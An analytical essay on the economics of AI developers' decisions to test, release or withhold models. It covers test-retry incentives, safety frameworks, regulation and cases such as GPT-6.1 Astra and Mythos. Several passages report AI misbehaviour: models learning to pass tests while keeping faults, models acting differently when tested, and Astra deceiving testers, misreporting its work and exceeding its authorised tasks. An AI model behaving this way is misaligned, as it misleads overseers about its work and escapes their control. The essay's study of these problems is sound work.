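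But the developer can test again after a failure. One pass brings confidence back to 70%, and another raises it above 90%, so the developer keeps testing until passes outnumber failures by one. If rounds are free and unlimited, every safe model eventually reaches this point, and so does one unsafe model in four. The audience then accepts 77.5% of models, almost as many as with the specially designed test, even though it has seen every result.

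*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm, such as a drug company, that pays for research and benefits from approval whether or not its product is good. The firm stops research as soon as the evidence is strong enough for approval. It gives up if the results become so poor that more research isn't worth the cost, so it abandons some good products. As research becomes cheaper and delay less costly, the outcome approaches the one that Kamenica and Gentzkow found.

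Henry and Ottaviani note that when the firm sees the results privately and chooses what to disclose, the outcome stays the same only if the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. Otherwise the developer can choose to report only the round that went well. In the example, an unsafe model passes at least one round 67% of the time if there are five rounds and 99% of the time if there are 20. An audience that doesn't know the number of rounds can therefore learn very little from a pass.

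An outside evaluator that can demand more evidence tends to demand a lot, because someone else pays for it. The firm may respond by giving up sooner on products with poor early results. Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator does better to announce in advance a slightly more lenient standard than it would otherwise use, so that the firm keeps testing. They compare these arrangements with the history of American drug law. Early in the twentieth century, companies could essentially start selling a drug whenever they liked. After a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data first, and amendments in 1962 let the regulator set standards for each stage of testing.

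Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is free and delay costs nothing, leaving the firm in charge lets too many harmful products through. But when research or delay is expensive enough, society can be better off with the firm in charge, because good products arrive sooner and the firm is less likely to give up on them. This argument has some force for an AI developer, because short automated tests are cheap but delay is expensive. However, Henry and Ottaviani count only the gains and losses of the firm and the evaluator, so their case for leaving the firm in charge is much weaker when the evaluators are customers and most of the harm would fall on other people.

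### Retraining the model until it passes

In all of these theories, testing reveals what the candidate is like but doesn't change it. A developer, unlike a voter, can retrain a candidate that fails and repeat the test as often as it likes.

Retraining a model that fails a test can remove the fault, but it can also teach the model to pass the test while leaving the fault in place. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions to users who claim to be writing a novel, and the developer trains it on 500 examples of such requests. The model may learn to recognise dangerous instructions and refuse them, which repairs the fault. But it may learn only to be careful when someone mentions a novel, in which case it will pass the same test and still give the instructions to a user who claims to be writing a play.

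In the earlier example, about 22 of every 100 models failed the test, and all of those were unsafe. Suppose the developer retrains these 22 until they pass, but only half of them become safe. All 100 models now pass, of which 81 are safe and 19 unsafe. More models are safe than before, but a pass justifies only 81% confidence, so an audience that requires 90% should reject them all. A pass would still justify 90% confidence only if retraining made at least nine in ten of the failed models safe. The developer would also never have rejected a model, and outsiders could not tell whether this was because it was good at repairing models or good at passing its own tests.

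A held-out test can help show whether retraining fixed a model's behavior or only taught it the test. The developer sets aside some test cases and does not use them to train the model or to decide how to train it. If a retrained model refuses 99% of the old requests but only 70% of the new ones, it has mostly learned the old test. The new cases should differ in more than wording. A hundred new requests about novels would not expose a model that had learned to be careful only about novels.

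A held-out test becomes less informative as the developer reuses it. If the developer looks at the result, retrains the model and tries the same cases again, it gradually selects for versions that do well on those cases, even though the model never trains on them. Several held-out sets, each used only once, would avoid this, but experts need a long time to write good test cases in a specialised field. Outsiders would also need to know how many versions the developer tried before one passed. A separate team or an outside organisation can keep the cases from the people who train the model.

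Keeping the test cases secret doesn't solve every problem. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

### Reasons to screen honestly

Both the persuasion example and Henry and Ottaviani's basic theory leave out the money a developer can lose when an unsafe model gets through. In the earlier release example, each unsafe model the developer caught saved it $4 billion, so it would want an accurate test. It would prefer unsafe models to pass only if each one cost it less than the $1 billion it gained by releasing a model instead of replacing it. Anything that raises the developer's own loss above that amount gives it a reason to find out whether the model is safe, although it may still accept far more risk than the public would.

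Reputation can discourage a developer from releasing a model it knows is unsafe. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a theory by Klein and Leffler in which sellers charge more than a product costs to make, and keep its quality high so that they can go on earning those profits. Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion of future profit if customers discovered that it had knowingly released an unsafe model. If the release would earn it $1 billion, it would come out ahead on average only if the chance of discovery was below 10%. Employees who talk to newspapers, as they did about GPT-4o, make discovery more likely. A developer that has fallen behind and has only $2 billion of future profit to lose could accept a chance of discovery of up to 50% for the same gain.

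Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, argue that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract customers and talented staff. They also expect regulation to encourage safety research, and point out that some of this research makes products more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful.

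Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better use of human feedback, nine were about safety evaluations, and none were mainly about risks from AI systems interacting with one another. This fits the view that companies work hardest on safety problems that also affect their products, but another 19 papers were about how models work internally, which has a less obvious commercial use. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies don't publish all their research. A count of papers also can't show whether a company is honest about its own test results.

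Customers who need reliable models can check them more directly. A bank that wants an AI system to process loan applications can try it on old applications before signing a contract, and the developer controls neither the test nor the result. Such tests work well for finding faults that appear often in ordinary use, but they do little to reveal whether the model would help a terrorist, because a bank has no reason to test for that.

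Grossman suggests a warranty for quality that buyers can't verify. A carmaker may be unable to prove that it builds its cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious if it refuses. Legal liability is like a warranty that the seller can't refuse, and it can also cover people who never bought the product. If the developer in the release rule had to pay for all $50 billion of harm, the highest chance it would accept that the model is unsafe would fall from 0.20 to 0.02, the same as the public's.

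Grossman assumes that a product's chance of breaking down depends only on its quality. The harm an AI model does also depends on how people use it, so a developer that offered a full warranty would have to pay for harm caused by careless customers and criminals. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their loss. The company could not pay for a large enough catastrophe, however strict the law was. Liability therefore gives developers more reason to test for moderate harms that can be traced to the model than for the worst ones.

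### When a rejection is convincing

A developer might also prove that it takes safety seriously by rejecting a model at great expense, much as workers prove their ability in Michael Spence's 1973 theory of education as a signal. In that theory, as Kamenica and Gentzkow describe it, education costs more able workers less. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the worker learned nothing useful, because a less able worker would have found it too expensive. The signal is informative only because of this difference in cost. If the degree cost both workers the same, either both would get it or neither would.

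A rejection can meet this condition if careful and careless developers expect different losses from releasing the model, even though both lose the same sales by rejecting it. In the earlier example, release is worth $3 billion if nothing goes wrong and replacement is worth $2 billion. Suppose both developers believe there is a 0.25 chance that the model is unsafe. The careful developer counts the full $5 billion it would lose if it released an unsafe model, so it gains $250 million by rejecting the model, as before. The careless developer counts only $2 billion of that loss, perhaps because its managers expect to have left before most of the lawsuits arrive. It values release at $2.5 billion, so rejecting the model costs it $500 million.

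If a reputation for care is worth $300 million to either company, only the careful one will reject the model, so outsiders can learn from a rejection that the company is careful. If the reputation is worth $1 billion, the careless company will reject the model too. A rejection can therefore become less convincing as customers and regulators value it more.

The careless company may also have a cheaper way to earn the same reputation. Suppose it has a safe but disappointing model worth only $2.1 billion. Dropping it for the $2 billion replacement costs $100 million, and the company can publicly claim safety was the reason. To rule this out, outsiders need evidence that the rejected model was valuable, such as strong results in a customer preview or an already planned launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra before shelving it in September 2026, so that decision is at least a possible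 signal.

A careless developer could fake a short delay more easily than a rejection. At the earlier estimate of $86 million a week, a two-week delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $170 million, and it would willingly pay that for a reputation worth $300 million. A delay would have to last about a month before lost sales alone made it too expensive to fake.

Even when a careless developer would not have rejected a model, the rejection is evidence of the company's priorities, not of how accurate its tests are. In the persuasion example, the test failed 22 of 100 models. All 22 rejections were correct and possibly expensive, but about one in ten of the models that passed was still unsafe.

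## What safety frameworks promise about not releasing a model

A developer can try to set the conditions for releasing a model before building it. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. Many of these policies contain a non-deployment commitment, a promise not to release a model, or not to use it internally, if stated safety conditions are unmet. Keeping the promise becomes expensive only once a finished model fails the conditions, and the company can still rewrite the promise at that point.

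### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in their 1977 article *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose a government announces that it will never pay for dams on a flood plain, to discourage people from building houses there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them makes sense, and people who foresee that will build anyway. The best policy to announce differs from the best policy to carry out later, even though the government's aims haven't changed. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should bind themselves by rules instead of deciding afresh each time.

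Suppose a new model would add $500 million to a developer's profits, after allowing for its risks, and would cost $400 million to train (invented figures). The developer promises not to release the model if a test finds a certain dangerous ability, and it thinks there is a 10% chance of that. On average, the promise costs the developer $50 million. If regulators, customers and recruits value the promise at $100 million, the developer gains by making it and can do so sincerely.

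Then the model fails the test. The developer has already had most of the benefit of the promise, and keeping it now costs the full $500 million. If the developer had known the result before training, dropping the project would have cost it only $100 million, because it would have saved the $400 million training bill. That bill is now a sunk cost, but the developer isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy, because it has a finished product that it no longer needs to pay for. It will keep its word only if breaking it would cost at least $500 million in lost trust, penalties or departing staff.

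Expectations inside the company also matter. If product teams believe that a missing safeguard will stop the launch, they will build the safeguard in time. If they expect managers to waive the rule, they may leave the work until late, and a waiver will then look like the practical choice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the pressure to build safeguards before launch a "forcing function" and lists it among the policy's past successes.

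### The early pledges

Anthropic made the best-known pledge in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally set out capability levels with matching safeguards and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

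OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, set risk limits on both deployment and development. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if its risk was "high" or lower.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments made no exception for cases where a competitor was less careful. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce the agreement.

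Anthropic changed its policy several times before it dropped the pause pledge, and Anthropic (2026) records these revisions. In October 2024 it admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. It also stopped naming in advance the exact tests that would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new level before it developed models at the level below. Anthropic had a plausible reason for each change. For example, a test chosen a year ahead may measure the wrong thing. But the changes left more to Anthropic's judgement when it would already have a model to release.

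The timing of the May 2025 revision looks worse. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its next security standard had to protect against, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not much affect the risks in question, and it may well have been right. But a reader can't tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion with no launch approaching.

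### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer commits the company to pause on its own. Anthropic now separates the steps it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards and others carry on without them, the companies with the weakest protections determine the pace of development. The company that paused can also no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

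Whether the argument holds depends on what customers do during the pause. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each serve half the market. The expected harm would be 1 unit if everyone used the careful developer's new model, 0.5 if everyone used its older model, and 3 if everyone used the careless developer's new model. With both new models on sale, the total is 2. If the careful developer withholds its new model, the total rises to 3 if all its customers move to the rival and falls to 1.75 if they all stay with the older model. On these figures, pausing reduces the harm as long as fewer than one in five of the careful developer's customers leave. Many customers would probably stay for a short pause, but more would leave as the rival improved.

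This example leaves out Anthropic's other worry, that falling behind reduces a developer's influence on research and regulation. It also leaves out how racing affects everyone else. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example while staying at the frontier encourages competitors both to copy its safety practices and to speed up. If so, Anthropic creates some of the pressure it cites when arguing that a pause looks futile.

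Any developer can also believe, and argue, that it is the careful one and that its customers would go somewhere worse. Developers are poor judges of this, since the conclusion is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to them.

Other critics objected less to the new policy than to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that a company must answer for breaking its word, and for making promises it was always going to break, even if breaking them was right. He adds that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had promised to, if the pause would make no sense.

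The old pledge was never unconditional, though many readers thought it was. Earlier versions let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk. This kind of misunderstanding can do harm, because a government that expects a company to stop itself has less reason to prepare a way to stop it. Announcing the change was better than keeping wording that Anthropic no longer intended to follow.

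Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. The sequence resembles Kydland and Prescott's problem, in which the pressure to change a rule grows as the day it will apply gets closer. But people inside Anthropic had been arguing for the rewrite for about a year, so one model's results can't explain it.

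### Anthropic's current terms

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the old pledge. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty to hold back | A model able to automate AI research, in two competitive situations | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
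| What the duty covers | Development and deployment | Release and some internal use at High, development as well at Critical |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and trust | Chief executive or a delegate, though the board may reverse the decision |
| Main exception | No duty if a careless rival is close behind | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system with less protection |
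| What outsiders see | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Test results and reasons for major releases, possibly redacted |

Anthropic now has a duty to delay only for what it calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A model that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon does not trigger the duty. For that risk, Anthropic promises to keep protections, such as filters and access controls, at least as strong as its present ones. It expects them to be adequate but does not guarantee that they will be.

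Anthropic's duty to delay a highly capable model depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a careless competitor has similar capabilities or will soon have them, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

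Delay is least damaging in these two situations, because a leader loses few customers by waiting and careful rivals may be waiting too. Anthropic has made no promise for when a careless rival is close and delay would be more damaging. This avoids commitments that Anthropic would probably break, but it also means the commitments add little restraint where commercial pressure is strongest.

The duty can also expire before Anthropic has solved the problem. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, needs eight months to make a model safe, and regards any lead of two months or less as insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing while it waits, the duty expires after three months. The duty is more likely to expire before a serious fault is fixed than before a minor one is, because serious faults take longer to repair.

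Anthropic has changed the definition of the triggering threshold twice since February. In July it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress have slowed. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The clarification is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also narrows the only condition that can oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

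Anthropic may tighten its terms again. Its October roadmap includes a planned policy framework covering both the speed of AI research and dangerous releases (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed its next training run by six weeks (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company called the training delay proactive. Weeks earlier, thezvi had concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that it would not slow down on its own, so the written terms understated what the company was willing to do.

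### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI ties its duties to defined model abilities, regardless of what its competitors do. A model reaches the High level in biology, for instance, if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

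The Critical level covers more extreme abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI says it will halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest clause in either company's text, because it applies before the model is finished. But OpenAI hadn't written the Critical standard when it made the promise, so OpenAI itself decides what it must do to resume work.

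Under Section 4.3 of the framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

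Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable system whose filters stop 50%. OpenAI could reduce its own filters to 60%, arguing that attackers will use the rival's system anyway, and still be more careful than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. The main protection against this is the requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

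OpenAI's exception is still narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has behaved carelessly. Anthropic is bound only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. It expects to often lack the information to tell, in which case it has to use its judgement. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, so this difference in the burden of proof could decide many cases.

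In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic approved of OpenAI's attention to the risks of using misaligned models internally, but said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The objection is fair, because an official who is 60% sure that the risk is sufficiently minimised and one who is 99% sure could both approve a release under the same wording.

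### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework. It said the document, which largely dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

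OpenAI invites suspicion by rewriting its strictest rule just as a model may have triggered it. It has a partial defence, because it wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It also tightened several practices before it had rewritten the framework. For example, it made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. But by August, OpenAI could no longer be sure that it would update the framework before a model reached Critical.

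OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI post of 18 November, describes a three-stage process of research in isolated systems, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. It did not say in the post whether the exception for careless rivals remains or what the Critical standard is.

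### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, and Meta and xAI followed in 2025. All three may have changed their terms since their 2025 versions. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Once a model reaches one of these levels, a governance body inside the company must approve the written case for its safety before external release. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards do society little good unless other developers adopt them too, a milder version of Anthropic's argument. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but the public would not necessarily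 learn that it had broken a promise.

Meta used plainer language in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It said it would not release a model it rated high risk until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and would stop developing a model it rated critical. Meta's own leaders made these decisions. The critical rating applied only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's release of a similar system could lower a model's rating without making the model any safer.

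xAI chose numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for instance about making weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can repeat a published test, so they are more likely to notice if xAI misses such a target than if Anthropic accepts a weak argument. But a clear limit can also be a lax one, since a model that was dishonest in 49% of the test cases would pass.

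### What the law adds

California and New York have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer may change its framework but must publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, and the state cannot block a release. Such a fine would hardly affect the decision in the example of a promise that costs $500 million to keep, though the publicity might.

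New York came closer to regulating releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the ban and followed California's approach of publishing and reporting.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, and Meta has refused. The AI Act applies to all five. The European Commission doesn't approve models before release, but since August 2026 the Act has allowed it to keep a general-purpose model off the European market by requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a developer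 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, whose revenue thezvi puts at $35 billion for the 12 months to September, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion. That would outweigh the $500 million in the example if the company thought it had at least an even chance of paying it.

The laws may not bind a company to its most prominent promises. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its regulatory obligations. If a company promises less about withholding models in its legal document, it could break its voluntary pledge without breaking the law. The legal document can also be broader. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary framework in April 2025 but includes harmful manipulation in its regulatory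 one.

### Do the terms resist the pull of a finished model?

A developer could keep a finished model's value from swaying the release decision by setting the conditions for release early, giving the decision to someone with no interest in the sale, or making the conditions hard to change. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set some conditions early, but they have done less to hand over the decision or make the conditions hard to change.

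OpenAI defines in advance which model abilities count as dangerous, so it can't change the definition after seeing the results without also changing its framework. It leaves open how good the safeguards must be. Anthropic once listed specific controls for future models, but it found the lists too rigid and now asks for a strong argument instead. An argument can fit circumstances that nobody foresaw, but the people judging it will already have a model waiting to be sold.

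OpenAI's new stages should help more, because a model that fails an early review has fewer customers waiting for it and no launch date. By then the developer has paid for pretraining, but it may not have paid for all the later training or promised the model to anyone. Anthropic has added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models.

Neither company separates the release decision from the business. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The chief executive, who is responsible for the company's sales as well as its safety, has the final say unless the board steps in. In late July 2026, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which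 had assessed the most extreme risks, and divided its biological and cyber work among other teams. No single group now has those risks as its only job. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, notes that OpenAI still treats the framework as the basis of its approach.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the most useful separation in either text, because it brings in disinterested people when the company is using the argument that suits it best. Its value depends on the trust's independence, but thezvi points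 out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Outside reviewers can't delay a release, though they can embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk, although the trust can request one at other times. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic may already be using or selling the model by then. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

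Employees may be the better safeguard. Anthropic shows the unredacted reports to at least 200 of them, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Many of those employees own shares, but any one of them could tell a journalist if the company broke its policy.

Both companies can also change their terms at short notice. Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. OpenAI's leadership approves changes to its framework through the same process as its other safety decisions. Either company can immediately apply a new version to a model it has already trained. A developer could avoid this problem by promising that the policy in force when training begins will govern the resulting model's release, except where a later version is stricter, but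 neither company has made that promise.

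## Models that were withheld, delayed or withdrawn

Developers can rewrite their promises at short notice, so what they do with finished models is better evidence of how reluctant they are to reject one. Several have withheld a model, restricted access to it or withdrawn it. Few had to choose only between releasing the model and abandoning it, because a developer can usually do something in between.

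| Outcome | What the developer does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Trains the model further before releasing it | GPT-6.1 Astra (still unreleased in mid-November 2026) |
| Restriction | Releases it only to chosen users, or without some of its abilities | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra |
| Delay | Releases it later than it could have | GPT-2, the first Claude, Gemini 3 Deep Think, Meta's Muse, some new Claude models |
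| Internal use only | Keeps it for its own staff | Under discussion at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Rollback | Restores the previous version after release | An April 2025 update to GPT-4o |
| Abandonment | Gives it up for good | None public for a finished flagship on safety grounds |

Therefore, no large developer has publicly abandoned a finished flagship because it was unsafe. This is weaker evidence of reluctance than it seems. Suppose large developers have finished 30 flagships, and each had a 1 in 30 chance of being unsafe enough to abandon (both numbers are invented). Even if developers always made the right choice, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no abandonments, since (29/30)^30 is about 0.36. Most faults should also lead to repair rather than abandonment, because the base model and the training data can be reused after a rejection.

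### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI came closest to abandoning a flagship on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. It had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own testing. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions.

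Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent finishes more of its work but may also carry on when it should stop and ask.

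News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, as did Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved the model, and Israel National News went further with the headline *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI settled most of this in a post of 18 November, which named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back because they needed more time, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). OpenAI also said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

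The delay has probably cost OpenAI some money. If its annualised revenue was $50 billion, as it reportedly told investors, it was earning about $960 million a week. If GPT-6.1 Astra had gone on sale in mid-October and raised sales by 5% to 10%, it would have added between $290 million and $580 million in revenue by the end of November, before subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers.

Even so, the decision is a weak test of whether sunk costs make developers reluctant to reject a finished model, because OpenAI gave up so little. GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, stayed on sale. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol appeared within days. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

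In the original example, release was worth $1 billion more than replacement and an unsafe model cost the developer $5 billion, so under the release rule the developer would accept up to a 0.20 chance that the model was unsafe. If releasing GPT-6.1 Astra were worth only $300 million more than waiting to repair it, that limit would fall to 0.06, and a developer that cared only about its own profits would reject the model at a fairly low level of doubt.

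The sunk cost may also have been modest. *Path to Astra* refers to reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra probably reused an existing base model. If the additional training cost $100 million and managers added a fifth of that to the value of release, the limit would rise only from 0.06 to 0.064, so managers who hated waste could easily have made the same decision.

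OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A coding agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and customers would soon notice. The decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would give up sales to protect people who aren't its customers, for example by withholding a model that could help someone make a weapon.

The timing made a rejection more valuable to OpenAI's reputation. The news came the day before both its developer conference and a planned meeting between AI executives and President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over models that had misbehaved in testing. But the Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the test results, but the company had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing fault in its own model.

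### Mythos, GPT-2 and restricted release

Anthropic probably gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but did not put on general sale. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's safety team had found the model could discover and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when asked to. Anthropic let about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals did. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

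Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at four months in a post on X on 21 October. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June, when stronger protections against cyberattacks were in place. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he said.

Four months may overstate the deliberate delay, because Anthropic would have needed some of the time between February and April to test the model and prepare a launch anyway. If it could otherwise have started selling the model on the day of the announcement, the deliberate delay was about two months.

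The loss is also hard to see in Anthropic's sales. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, and Fable 5 came out more than three-quarters of the way through it. Revenue might have grown faster if Mythos had been on general sale, but Anthropic was already short of chips. Losing its lead could still matter later. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses.

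While it waited, Anthropic could still learn from its partners how the model performed and continue developing the same class of model. The restricted version has become a lasting product line, since Anthropic also limits the model's November successor, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations.

Outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos better than OpenAI's claims about GPT-6.1 Astra, because dozens of partner companies had used Mythos. Not all of these partners were disinterested, since Google is also an investor in Anthropic. The partners could confirm what Mythos could do, but not when Anthropic would otherwise have released it. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction.

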